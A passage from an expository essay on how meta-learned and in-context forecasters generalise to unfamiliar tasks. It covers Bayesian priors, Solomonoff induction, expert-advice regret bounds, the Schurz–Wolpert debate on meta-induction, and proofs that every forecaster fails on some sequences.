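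It is also hard to predict which networks will succeed. Networks on both sides of the transition did well inside their caps, so a developer who tested them only on tasks from Q could not tell them apart.

### Unfamiliar instructions

A prompt for a language model usually contains an instruction as well as examples, and the instruction may be unfamiliar even if the task is not. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". A model may have seen the word mostly in programming, where it means "undo".

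If training never paired an instruction with the intended task, Bayes' rule gives that task a probability of zero once the model has read the instruction, and no number of examples can raise that probability. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model's scores change smoothly between similar instructions, so an unfamiliar instruction provides only a finite amount of evidence against the intended task. If that amount is 12 bits and each example adds 2 bits in the task's favour, the evidence is balanced after six examples and favours the task by 20 bits after sixteen. In general, the error from confusing the task with others falls exponentially with the number of examples.

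This result holds under four conditions:

- The task itself had a positive weight in training.
- The examples distinguish it from every other task the model might consider.
- The prompt uses the same unfamiliar instruction throughout.
- The real network stays close to the idealised predictor for which the theorem holds.

The examples "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris" fail the second condition because they fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Adding "Australia: Sydney" rules out "name the capital". The third condition matters because each example with a new unfamiliar label adds another penalty. If each label subtracted 2.5 bits and each example added 2, every additional example would produce a net loss of 0.5 bits.

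Tong and colleagues tested the third condition on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a language model from Alibaba. They gave it examples of correct sums written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. As the number of examples grew to 50, the probabilities of the correct digits became less sensitive to each additional example. When the sign varied at random, the probabilities kept changing sharply with each example. Nobody knows exactly what this model saw in training, so the experiment compares consistent signs with inconsistent ones and doesn't prove that either had a training weight of zero.

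### New tasks made of familiar steps

When a task has a weight of zero, examples alone cannot lead an ideal Bayesian adapter to select it. But a system can sometimes perform the task as a series of tasks it knows. For example, adding 4,813,276 and 2,154,918 may be new to a model that has only added numbers of up to six digits. The model can add 481,327 and 215,491, multiply the result by ten, and then add 14, the sum of the last digits.

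Tong and colleagues prove that the error of such a chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps, so ten steps with an error of 1% each give a total error of at most 10%. Every step must be a task with a positive training weight, and the examples must identify that task. Someone must also supply the plan, and the model must receive each step as a separate prompt.

Researchers gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, extra training on the steps of a plan for seven-digit addition. The probabilities it assigned to the correct results stayed fairly steady from step to step. An alternative plan, which needed seven-digit additions along the way, did worse than asking the model for the answer directly.

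The gain from combining steps can be large. Twenty familiar operations make 3.2 million different chains of five steps, and training need not have included any of them as a whole. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute randomly generated programs in a simple programming language. It then correctly executed programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication. The language can express any computation, so in principle its programs can chain steps without limit.

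In both cases, though, the system is told what to do. A flu forecaster in a new region has only the region's past figures and must infer which process produced them. For chains of familiar steps, we need to assume only that the steps are stable, not whole tasks, which is a much weaker assumption. But the theorem does not cover how the system discovers the plan.

### The price of breadth

The obvious remedy for improbable tasks is to train on more kinds of task. If an ideal adapter gives M tasks equal weight, not knowing which one it faces adds at most log₂ M bits to its total loss, so doubling the number of tasks raises that limit by only one bit. But most of this extra loss comes in the first few observations, and meta-learning is meant to do well with few observations.

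Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on a broad range of tasks lose accuracy when examples are few. On tasks inside their own cap, networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, when there were few examples. Networks trained on wide caps only did about as well as least squares. The difference is largest before the learner has seen any examples. A learner that knows the task lies in a cap of 15 degrees can guess the cap's centre, with a squared error of at most 0.07. If the task may lie anywhere on the sphere, the best guess is zero, with a squared error of 1. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which a model that specialises in the structure its training tasks share does better on tasks with that structure and worse on others.

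Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examine a less drastic way to broaden training, which is to keep the typical tasks but include more extreme ones. Distributions that do this have heavy tails: their probabilities fall slowly with distance from the centre. Azizian and Hasan prove that an ideal Bayesian adapter's error in identifying a task θ after T examples is at most of the order of

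(log 1/π(θ) + log T) / T

where π(θ) is the training distribution's density at θ. If the density there is zero, the error need not disappear.

The value of log 1/π(θ) depends heavily on the shape of the tails. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, it is about 73 bits under a normal distribution but only about 14 bits under a heavy-tailed one, a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom scaled to the same variance. At two standard deviations, the heavy-tailed distribution gives the larger value, 5.3 bits compared with 4.2.

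Transformers trained on linear regression followed this pattern. Those trained on a light-tailed distribution of tasks did best when the test tasks had shifted a little, and those trained on a heavy-tailed one did best when the test tasks had shifted a lot. These results came from an unlimited supply of training tasks. When the supply was small, heavy tails lost their advantage on distant tasks. A second theorem accounts for this. The heavier the tails, the more tasks a network needs before its training loss reliably predicts its loss on new tasks, because a few extreme tasks can dominate the average.

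Meta-learning also needs more training tasks when the observations within a task depend strongly on each other. In simulations of random processes with long memories, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence was strong but barely changed it when the dependence was weak. This is a problem for forecasting epidemics, because successive observations are closely related and there have been few past epidemics.

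Training tasks can also be made more varied by drawing them from different subjects. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) trained a network on small collections of images from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy, leaving one domain out for testing. They report that training on these varied collections improved performance outside the training domains and roughly matched training on a single large collection. But the part of the network that extracts visual features had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, so the missing domain was not entirely new.

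### A weight for every program

The broadest prior that anyone has defined precisely gives some weight to every source that a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. In the notation of Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, it gives a sequence x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so shorter programs count more. Some programs read random bits as they run, so the prior also covers coin flips, epidemics with random fluctuations, and sources that switch at random.

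The universal forecaster's extra loss on an improbable task is limited in the same way. If the shortest program for a source has K bits, the source has a weight of about 2^(−K), and the universal forecaster loses at most about K bits more than a forecaster that uses the source's true probabilities from the start. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the extra loss is at most about 1,000 bits in total, or 0.001 bits per observation over a million observations. The universal forecaster gives every computable source a positive weight, so it leaves none out.

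This includes sources whose tasks change. A program can describe a mint that closes, the order in which other mints replace it, or a rule for how that order changes. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) defines a learner that starts with weights over all universal priors, not just over programs, and revises them as it sees more data sets. He proves that the result is another universal prior of the original kind. Adding a level to the regress of task distributions gains nothing here, because the programs already cover every level that a program can describe.

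One serious difficulty is the choice of programming language. Young notes that a bad choice can make the limit arbitrarily large. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, but that constant may exceed the amount of data anyone will ever have.

The forecasts are also impossible to compute. There are infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a given program will eventually produce more output or run forever without doing so.

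An approximation to the universal forecaster may lose its guarantee. Li and Teng prove that a forecaster within η bits of the universal one can have a total error of the order of η · 2^K on infinitely many sources. With η = 0.001 and K = 30, this is about a million. A tiny approximation error therefore leaves almost no useful guarantee for complicated sources, although its effect remains small when averaged over the universal prior.

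Grau-Moya and colleagues nevertheless trained networks towards this ideal. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict outputs of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better. Transformers trained only on these outputs were slightly more accurate than random guessing on 15 other problems, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In related experiments, transformers trained directly on those problems did poorly on sequences four times as long as those in training.

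The random programs also have little in common with the tasks people care about. A random program could print the works of Shakespeare, but Grau-Moya and colleagues would almost never draw one that did. They point out that language models have an advantage here, because people wrote most of their training data. They also prove that developers can make useful programs more likely without giving any program a weight of zero. But to decide which programs will be useful, developers must again guess which tasks will turn up.

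### Whether a fixed program is a stable world

A program's text doesn't change while it runs, so the assumption that some program generates the data looks like the stable-world assumption again, moved to the highest possible level.

By itself, this assumption excludes almost nothing, because for any finite record of events, however chaotic, there is a program that prints it. The assumption is then as empty as the claim that everything is stationary at some level.

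The length of the program is what matters. A forecaster who always gives 0 and 1 equal chances loses one bit per symbol. If a program without random bits produces the sequence, the universal forecaster is certain to do better only once the sequence has more symbols than the program has bits. Suppose the source changes from time to time and each change takes 50 bits to describe. If it changes every 10,000 symbols, these descriptions add 0.005 bits per symbol to the limit. If it changes every 100 symbols, they add half a bit per symbol, and the limit is never much better than half the loss of guessing. (When the changes are random, a short program may describe how they arise. But then even a forecaster who knew the program would be surprised by each change.)

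A universal forecaster still needs a stable world, but only in the sense that new developments must be rare or regular enough to describe briefly. No particular source, task or distribution has to persist. This is a much weaker assumption than that Q persists, and it makes stability a matter of degree. It also partly addresses Gigerenzer's point that under uncertainty the list of outcomes is incomplete, because a string of bits can record an event that nobody had thought of. But a program that predicts such an event may be very long, in which case the forecaster will learn of the event only when it happens.

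No trained adapter comes close to this ideal. Its weights reflect the tasks it was trained on and the biases of its training algorithm, so it can fail on a task that training made improbable, even if the task has a short description. The result of Goddard and colleagues is encouraging because their networks generalized usefully beyond their training tasks, but nobody has proved that networks will do so in general.

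The universal prior also has a guarantee that holds even if no program generated the data. The inequality ξ(x) ≥ w · P(x) holds for every sequence x, so P need not describe how x arose. It can be any forecasting method that a program can carry out, such as the recency heuristic. On every sequence, the universal forecaster's total loss exceeds that method's by at most about the length of the method's program. Both may still forecast badly if the world follows no program.

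## Guarantees that assume nothing about how tasks arise

A learner that compares itself only with a short list of methods has a guarantee similar to the universal forecaster's and, unlike that forecaster, is easy to compute. Computer scientists call this approach prediction with expert advice. It is the most serious attempt to avoid assuming stability at any level, because the guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the learner's method and wants it to fail.

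### Weighing several experts

An expert is anything that makes forecasts, such as a person, the recency heuristic or a trained adapter. In each round, N experts forecast whether an event will happen, the learner makes its own forecast from theirs, and then the outcome is revealed. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight.

Hedge starts every expert with a weight of 1. After a round in which an expert loses ℓ (a number from 0 to 1), the learner multiplies that expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η sets how fast weights fall. The learner's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. If experts with 70% of the weight predict rain, the rest predict no rain, and it stays dry, the learner loses 0.7. If the learner must answer yes or no, it can say yes with probability 0.7, which is then its chance of being wrong.

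The learner has to divide its bets among the experts. Suppose one expert always says yes, another always says no, and the learner copies whichever has been right more often. An opponent who always picks the outcome the learner didn't predict can make it wrong in all 1,000 rounds, even though one of the experts is right in at least 500 of them.

The proof for Hedge tracks the total weight of all the experts. A round in which the learner loses ℓ multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), so heavy losses shrink it quickly. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−ηL\*) if that expert's loss over all rounds is L\*. If the learner's own loss after T rounds is L, then

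e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8), so L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For 1,000 rounds and 10 experts, each mistake reduces an expert's weight by about 13%, and regret is at most about 34. The proof assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from. A learner that doesn't know the number of rounds in advance has to adjust the learning rate η as it goes, and its guarantee is weaker. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) gives a bound for this case of about 85 in the same example.

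If the best expert is wrong 20 times in 1,000 rounds, the learner will be wrong at most about 54 times on average. If every expert is wrong half the time, the guarantee allows the learner about 534 errors, more than the 500 or so expected from a coin toss. The guarantee therefore holds without any stability, but it is useful only if the sequence is stable enough for at least one expert to suit it for most of its length. That expert may itself adapt to changes, but its success then depends on the assumptions built into its way of adapting.

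### When the best expert changes

A single expert is a weak standard if different experts are good at different times. In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth instead compared the learner with sequences of experts, such as "expert 3 until round 400, then expert 7". We can bound the learner's extra loss by treating each sequence as an expert and counting the sequences. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ sequences with five switches, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number.

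| Switches allowed in 1,000 rounds | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34 |
| 1 | 76 |
| 5 | 147 |
| 50 | 392 |
| 200 | 685 |

The bound includes a term for the amount of change, which is what a sceptic worries about. If the comparison may switch in every round, the formula gives 1,073, which is more than the learner could lose.

Herbster and Warmuth's method avoids keeping 5 × 10¹⁸ weights. After every round, it moves a small share of each expert's weight to the others, so an expert with a long bad record keeps enough weight to recover quickly. The assumed swap probability had the same effect for the Bayesian forecaster facing a two-state source.

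### Whole tasks in place of rounds

The items in the sequence can also be whole tasks, and the experts can be finished adapters. With ten adapters and 1,000 tasks, Hedge's average loss per task is at most 0.034 above that of the best adapter. The earlier formula for choosing among candidates on past tasks gives the same bound, but it requires independent tasks from one Q, and this result doesn't. However, this guarantee covers only the 1,000 tasks that the learner met while it was still adjusting its weights. If the developer then picks the best adapter and stops adjusting, the guarantee does not extend to task 1,001.

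Most meta-learners choose from a continuous range of options instead of a list of ten. In 2019 Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced online meta-learning, where tasks arrive one at a time and regret measures how much worse the learner does than the best shared starting point in hindsight. The same year, Mikhail Khodak and colleagues proved regret bounds that improve as the tasks become more similar.

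Denevi, Stamos and Pontil (2020), in *Online Parameter-Free Learning of Multiple Low Variance Tasks*, show where the similarity comes in. Each of their tasks is to predict outputs as a weighted sum of inputs. The learner starts each task from a shared list of coefficients, θ, and adjusts it after every example. If the inputs and the slope of the loss are at most 1, its regret on a task with n examples is at most

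1 + (2.83 + √ln(1 + 24d²n²)) · d · √n

Here d is the distance from θ to the coefficients we compare the learner with. The bound holds for any data, in any order. With 100 examples, the bound is about 696 for d = 10, 64 for d = 1 and 7 for d = 0.1.

Suppose the best coefficients for every task lie within a distance of 1 from some point that is 10 away from zero. A learner that starts from this point instead of from zero cuts its bound to about a tenth. If the best coefficients are instead scattered evenly in all directions at a distance of 10 from zero, no shared starting point is better than zero, so meta-learning a starting point gains nothing. Denevi and colleagues also prove that, for every sequence of tasks, a learner can find a good θ by updating it after each example or after each task. But even the best θ is useful only if the tasks resemble each other.

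Khodak and colleagues also treated environments that change over time. When the learner is compared with a starting point that can move between tasks, the bounds grow with the distance that point travels, even if its movement follows a predictable rule. In Pentina and Lampert's example, the correct line turns by 30 degrees from one task to the next, so its coefficients circle around zero. The best fixed starting point is zero, and a moving one has to travel a long way, although a learner that knew the angle could predict each new line exactly. To benefit from the rule of change, the learner needs an expert that uses it.

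### Schurz's answer to Hume

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks these results solve Hume's problem. He calls ordinary inference from past events to future ones *object-induction*, and inference from the past success of methods *meta-induction*. His preferred form of meta-induction is a version of Hedge whose experts are all the methods *accessible* to a person, meaning those whose forecasts and track records the person can observe.

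Schurz's argument has two steps. The first is a mathematical result that in every possible world, the success rate of meta-induction approaches or exceeds that of the best accessible method. This includes worlds with genuine clairvoyants, because meta-induction will come to follow any clairvoyant whose forecasts are accessible. Schurz argues that a method with this property is justified even if nobody can show that it is reliable, since it may still be "the best of a bad lot". Henderson traces the idea to Hans Reichenbach, who compared induction to an operation on a gravely ill patient. The operation is justified even if the doctor knows only that nothing else could help.

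The second step is empirical. So far, object-induction has predicted better than its accessible rivals, such as soothsaying, so Schurz argues that meta-induction justifies continuing to use it. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the first step did not rely on induction.

The mathematics of the first step is sound. Its main weakness is that it compares methods only with the others in the pool. A companion paper to *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* by Sterkenburg (2019) objects that people keep inventing new methods, so a fixed pool is not enough. Schurz cites a theorem that lets the pool grow, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. That answers the objection, but a pool of poor methods still gives poor forecasts, as Schurz says. The first step therefore shows that a forecaster can follow a sensible policy without assuming that Q persists, but not that the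 policy will forecast well.

### Wolpert's objection about priors

Wolpert applies his no-free-lunch theorem to expert advice by treating each round as an input and its outcome as the label. If we average over all sequences, or over all priors on sequences, every way of combining the experts is wrong in the next round half the time, whatever the experts' records. The regret bounds remain true because they compare the learner with its experts on the same sequence. But Wolpert argues that, under the usual Bayesian theory of decisions, such comparisons give no reason to prefer one method to another. He also considers the bounds weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't revise them after every observation.

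An example with two experts, one that always says yes and one that always says no, shows how both results can be true. Over 1,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most about 19, so it loses at most 19 on the two constant sequences and at most 519 on any sequence. Its average loss over all sequences is exactly 500, the same as a coin's, because it does slightly worse than the coin on a huge number of irregular sequences and much better on a few regular ones. The learner that imitates the leader also averages 500, but it can lose 1,000.

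Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that a uniform average over priors is itself a uniform prior. In his example, averaging an event's unknown probability p over all values from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, the same as assuming a fair coin. This works for one event but not for a series. If p stays the same from round to round, the average favours regular sequences, which is why the adapter from the mixed mint forecasts 0.80 after three heads. Schurz's conclusion is still right about Wolpert's average, because that average runs over all distributions on whole sequences and so gives each sequence the same probability.

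Schurz adds that this prior assigns zero probability to the set of all infinite sequences on which meta-induction permanently beats inferior methods, and he sees no reason to rule those out in advance. For short sequences, he argues that meta-induction combines high success in regular worlds with protection against large losses in others. Wolpert points out that choosing the method with the worst record succeeds under some priors. Schurz replies that if that policy is in the pool, meta-induction will come to follow it wherever it works best.

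Wolpert and Schurz disagree mainly about what counts as a reason to prefer one forecasting method to another. Someone who believes the uniform prior and cares only about the expected number of mistakes has no reason to prefer Hedge to flipping a coin, but a limit on regret can still be valuable to someone without a prior they trust. Wolpert's objection does show that the limit alone is no evidence that the next forecast will beat chance, which is why Schurz needs his second step.

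### From meta-induction back to ordinary induction

Henderson accepts the first step for the sake of argument and attacks the second. Meta-induction and object-induction are different methods, and only meta-induction has the guarantee. Object-induction may get the largest weight because it has a better record than its rivals, but the weighted forecast can still differ from object-induction's forecast. Sterkenburg therefore suggested a stronger premise, that object-induction has done so much better than the rest that the two forecasts are now practically the same.

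Henderson replies that a method isn't justified just because it agrees with a justified one. A coin toss may happen to give the same forecast as careful scientific reasoning, but that doesn't justify forecasting by coin toss. Justification could carry over if both methods succeeded for the same reason, but meta-induction succeeds by using whichever methods work, while object-induction succeeds, if it does, because the world is regular in some way.

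Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, agrees that the condition Henderson rejects is too strong, but says his argument needs only a much weaker one. His reply has some merit. A person who has calculated the weights knows why the two forecasts agree today, unlike the person who tosses a coin. But the first person's reason for acting on today's forecast still comes from the weights, and lasts only as long as they keep updating them.

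Suppose, for example, that an adapter is right in each of 1,000 rounds, while a simple rule is wrong in 300. Then the world changes, and for the next 1,000 rounds the adapter is always wrong and the rule is always right. A user who chose the adapter for its record and kept it makes 1,000 mistakes in total. Hedge makes at most about 326, and a version that allows for one switch makes at most about 91. At round 1,000, all three would have given practically the same forecast.

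Sterkenburg raised a related objection, that meta-induction supports object-induction only for now and only for the next event. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, accepts the "for now", since future evidence can overturn any empirical justification. To go beyond the next event, he extends the prediction game to distant events and argues that meta-induction can support generalisations in the form of exchangeability. But he concedes that generalisations meant to hold forever need further principles. This concession is less damaging here than for laws of nature, because a user who relies on an adapter needs Q to last only for the period of use. The support still depends on a track record, though, and can be lost if that record worsens.

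Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, adds two problems. The first is how to tell which methods count as object-induction. Norton's theory doesn't seem to solve this, because it justifies each inference by particular facts and, as Bakshi points out, ignores track records. Marie Curie's inference about the crystals of radium chloride was good by Norton's standard before it had any record of success. The second is that many methods have exactly the same record as object-induction but will depart from it later, such as one that follows induction until next Tuesday and then predicts the opposite.

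Schurz's earlier answer to methods of that second kind uses the results on switching. A learner that tracks only the basic methods can also compete with every method that switches among them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This protects the learner's long-run success rate but doesn't show which method to trust at a particular time. Someone choosing between a flu adapter and the recency heuristic doesn't face the problem of identification, because the pool is a list of named programs. Henderson's objection still applies, because the guarantee covers the procedure that keeps reweighting the programs, not the program with the best record.

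### Whether a frozen network has a guarantee

Freezing a network's parameters doesn't rule out a guarantee, because the network can keep the experts' weights in its context. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) construct a two-layer transformer that does this with fixed parameters. It stores the logarithm of each expert's weight in a memory carried from round to round. Attention turns these values into a weighted average, and after each outcome the network adds to the stored values of the experts that were right.

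Training for low average loss does not give as strong a guarantee. An exactly Bayesian adapter treats the training tasks as experts, and its extra loss compared with the best of them is limited, but this is of little use if none of them suits the new sequence. A trained network may lack even that guarantee on sequences that were rare in training.

In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) study bets based on a model's forecasts. If the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, the expected regret is at most zero on sequences from that distribution, but it can be large on others. For example, a model trained on independent bits that are 1 a third of the time will always favour 0, so a bettor who follows it loses every round on a sequence of 1s. Even with a much better model, a bettor who always backs the likelier outcome will have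 high regret on some sequences, so the bets need some randomness when the forecast is close to even.

With such randomness, the adapter from the mixed mint does have low regret on every sequence. It forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 2), and Mohri and colleagues call it a Pólya urn. Its regret per round shrinks roughly as (log T)/√T. Training on that mint's coins would therefore give a guarantee if the network learned the formula exactly, but only because that particular Q happens to lead to a safe rule.

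For other models, Mohri and colleagues add a fallback. The system tracks how much more the model's bets have lost than the best fixed bet, and does the same for the urn. If the model falls too far behind the urn, the system uses the urn's forecasts from then on. This rarely happens on sequences like those in training. With two possible bets, 1,000 rounds and one choice of threshold, the fallback changes the probability of any set of sequences by at most 0.002. However, that threshold lets the model fall behind by about 0.35 per round by the end of the game. For a million rounds, the figure is 0.016, so the theorem is useful in practice mainly for long sequences.

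The fallback also needs a long memory, because two sources can look identical in every window of a given length and still require opposite forecasts. Mohri and colleagues prove that for some models with a limited context length, every replacement with the same context length either differs substantially from the original or has substantial regret on some sequence. A longer context solves this, and regret per round then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the added length.

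They also trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits. In the training data, each bit was 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. If the halves are swapped, a network that learned this pattern is right in only a third of the rounds, while always guessing the same bit is right in half. The researchers trained a second network on the same data plus urn sequences on which the first network had high regret, counting its errors only from the point where that regret had built up. The second network did as well as the first on the original pattern, and its regret became small on all eight test sources, four of which had drifting probabilities. But all eight sources were random, and none was an opponent who had studied the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained network has the worst-case guarantee of the rule it imitates.

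Anand and colleagues similarly found that a trained network need not learn a rule with a guarantee. They trained a small transformer to combine four experts, with accuracies between 30% and 90%, on games of up to 200 rounds. In games of 1,000 rounds, its regret was −21.1, compared with 4.9 for Hedge and −27.9 for the Bayesian method for these experts. Regret can be negative because a learner can do better than any single expert, for instance by betting against one that is usually wrong. The network behaved more like the Bayesian method than like Hedge. When the researchers changed the training data so that Hedge was the Bayesian method, the network's forecasts matched Hedge's almost exactly. So the network learned whatever rule was best for its Q, and that rule had a guarantee when it coincided with Hedge.

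Another approach is to train on regret itself, as *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) does with a very small network. This training doesn't provide a guarantee by itself, because low average regret on sampled sequences doesn't limit regret on the worst sequence. Establishing that limit takes a proof about what the trained network computes.

Putting the guarantee outside the network is easier. Schurz recommends that forecasters who think a specialised method suits their environment add it to the pool and run meta-induction on top. The adapter can then stay frozen while a few lines of ordinary code reweight it against simpler rules. Suppose a health service had done this with Google Flu Trends and the recency heuristic for the 438 weeks from 2007 to 2015, and no forecast was off by more than five percentage points. Hedge's average error would have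 been at most 0.14 points above that of the better method, which was the heuristic at 0.20. The combination's error would therefore have been at most 0.34, compared with Google's 0.38, and the service would not have had to decide in advance which method to trust. But it would have needed the official count after every forecast, whereas people who use a language model often never find out whether its answer was right.

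## Kinds of novelty that an in-context learner must fail on

A regret bound limits how far a learner falls behind its experts, but a new task may defeat all of them. Some failures follow from logic alone and affect every learner. Others depend on how somebody built or trained a particular learner, and a different learner could avoid them. In both cases, "must fail" means that some tasks of that kind defeat the learner, not that it fails on everything new. (The classification is a reconstruction, but most of the proofs are standard.)

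### Two tasks with the same context

If two tasks produce identical contexts but have different correct answers to the next question, a learner cannot be right on both, because it receives the same input and so gives the same answer, or the same probabilities, in each. If the two tasks are equally common and the learner has to pick one answer, it can be right at most half the time.

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks of this kind from physical formulas. For example, a loaded beam sags in proportion to 1/(width × depth³), so depth matters much more than width. If the width and depth are equal in every example, the examples cannot show which of the two numbers is the depth. For a new beam with the numbers 1 and 2, the formula gives 1/8 if the depth is 2 and 1/2 if the depth is 1.

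The researchers gave five such examples for each of 25 formulas to five large language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Scores ranged from +1 for predictions that followed the true roles of the two inputs to −1 for predictions that followed the swapped roles. With neutral names for the inputs, the median score was 0 for every type of formula. With the real names, it was between 0.61 and 0.98, and exchanging the two names made it negative. The names led the models to favor one task over the other, which would make their predictions wrong if somebody had mixed up the names.

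Giving the learner fifty more beams with equal sides, or updating its weights on them, would not help because both formulas fit such beams equally well. A single beam with unequal sides would show which formula is correct. More training can change which of the two tasks the learner gets right, but it cannot make the learner get both right.

The same holds when several answers are missing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe eight types of oatmeal, defined by temperature, colour and smell. After someone has tasted six, four labellings of the other two are still possible. Whatever they predict, both predictions are right under one labelling, both are wrong under another, and exactly one is right under each of the remaining two.

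### A change after the last observation

A change that comes after the learner's last observation is a special case. Suppose the source stays the same throughout one task but changes only after the last observation in another. The learner sees the same context in both tasks, but the next outcome differs.

In Castle's example, the share of doctor visits due to flu jumps from 2% to 5%. A forecaster who has only the figures up to the week before the jump must give the same forecast whether or not the jump is coming. Because 2% and 5% are three points apart, that forecast must miss by at least 1.5 points in one of the two cases. A forecast of 3.5% would halve the last-value rule's three-point miss at the jump, but it would also be wrong by 1.5 points in every week that the share stays at 2%.

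Only the first miss is unavoidable, and only if the two contexts are identical. An early sign, such as a report of a new virus strain, makes them differ, so the model can avoid even that miss. By the following week the observations include the jump, and a model that still predicts 2% does so because of its own assumptions.

A change in Q after training often doesn't force this kind of failure, because an adapter usually sees some observations from the new task before it has to forecast, and it may be able to tell from them that the task is unusual. The change is undetectable only if the new context could equally well have come from a familiar task, as with the four functions, where a label of 1 at a fitted both 11 and 10.

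### An environment that contradicts every forecast

At every step, the observations so far are compatible with either outcome. An opponent who can compute the forecast can therefore always choose the outcome that makes it wrong. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, gives the construction for any program p that predicts the next symbol of a sequence of 0s and 1s:

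x₁ = 1 − p(no data), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂), and so on

The program is wrong about every symbol. If it outputs probabilities instead of a single prediction, the opponent picks a symbol that the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. The program then loses at least one bit per symbol, so it never does better than a fair coin.

This construction produces the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 against both the recency heuristic, which repeats the last symbol, and the adapter from the mixed mint. After one head, the adapter gives heads a probability of 2/3, so the opponent chooses tails. After one head and one tail, the probability returns to 1/2.

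More training, a longer context, or updating the weights during use does not remove the problem, because the result is still a program with its own opposing sequence. Randomness gives partial protection. If a learner guesses by flipping a fair coin, an opponent who knows the probabilities but not how the coin will land cannot make it wrong more than half the time on average. A spammer who tests messages against a filter and sends only those that pass is fairly close to this kind of opponent.

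Hilary Putnam used the argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short modern proof that no method can meet both conditions. If a method were computable, a computer could also generate the sequence that contradicts its predictions, and the method would never learn that sequence. Solomonoff's universal forecaster avoids this problem only because no program can compute it.

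In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid made a similar point, that for every forecasting system there are sequences on which it is not calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which it gives a 70% chance of rain.

Legg showed that the opposing sequence is at most slightly more complex than the forecaster p, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of p and an instruction to reverse each prediction. Every simple forecaster therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a forecaster that can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate must itself need roughly n bits or more.

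This result favours complex models. The recency heuristic fails on alternation, one of the simplest patterns, while the sequence that contradicts the predictions of a network with billions of weights may take as long to describe as the network itself. The theorem allows for a large network that learns every simple pattern, but it does not show that any trained network does.

### Rivals that succeed where a method fails

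The sequence that one program fails on is easy for another. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves that every forecasting method has an "evil twin", which always predicts the opposite. A method learns a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. Exactly one of the twins is right at each step, so they never both learn the same sequence. For example, the recency heuristic learns every sequence that settles into a constant, and its twin learns every sequence that settles into alternation.

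There is also no best method, because any method can be extended into one that learns everything the original learns and more. The combined method follows the original until it makes an error, then switches to a second method that can predict some sequences the original cannot. It switches again after each later error. If either of the two methods eventually stops making errors on a sequence, the combined method makes at most one more error after that point, because that error would switch it to the method that no longer makes any.

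Belot also compares the number of successes and failures. Once a forecaster has made its last error, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it learns is determined by some finite beginning. We can arrange all finite beginnings in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all infinite sequences. In this sense, every method fails on far more sequences than it learns.

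A more lenient standard allows errors to continue as long as their share shrinks to zero. A forecaster that always predicts 1 then succeeds on any sequence of 1s with arbitrary symbols at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so it succeeds on uncountably many sequences. Belot proves that the sequences on which a forecaster succeeds are still rare in another sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns extending a sequence by as many symbols as they like. A player who wants the forecaster to fail can always win. On each turn, that player adds symbols the forecaster predicts wrongly until at least half of all its predictions so far are wrong.

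These comparisons cover all possible sequences. As with Wolpert's uniform average, they are no evidence about which sequences the world is likely to produce.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

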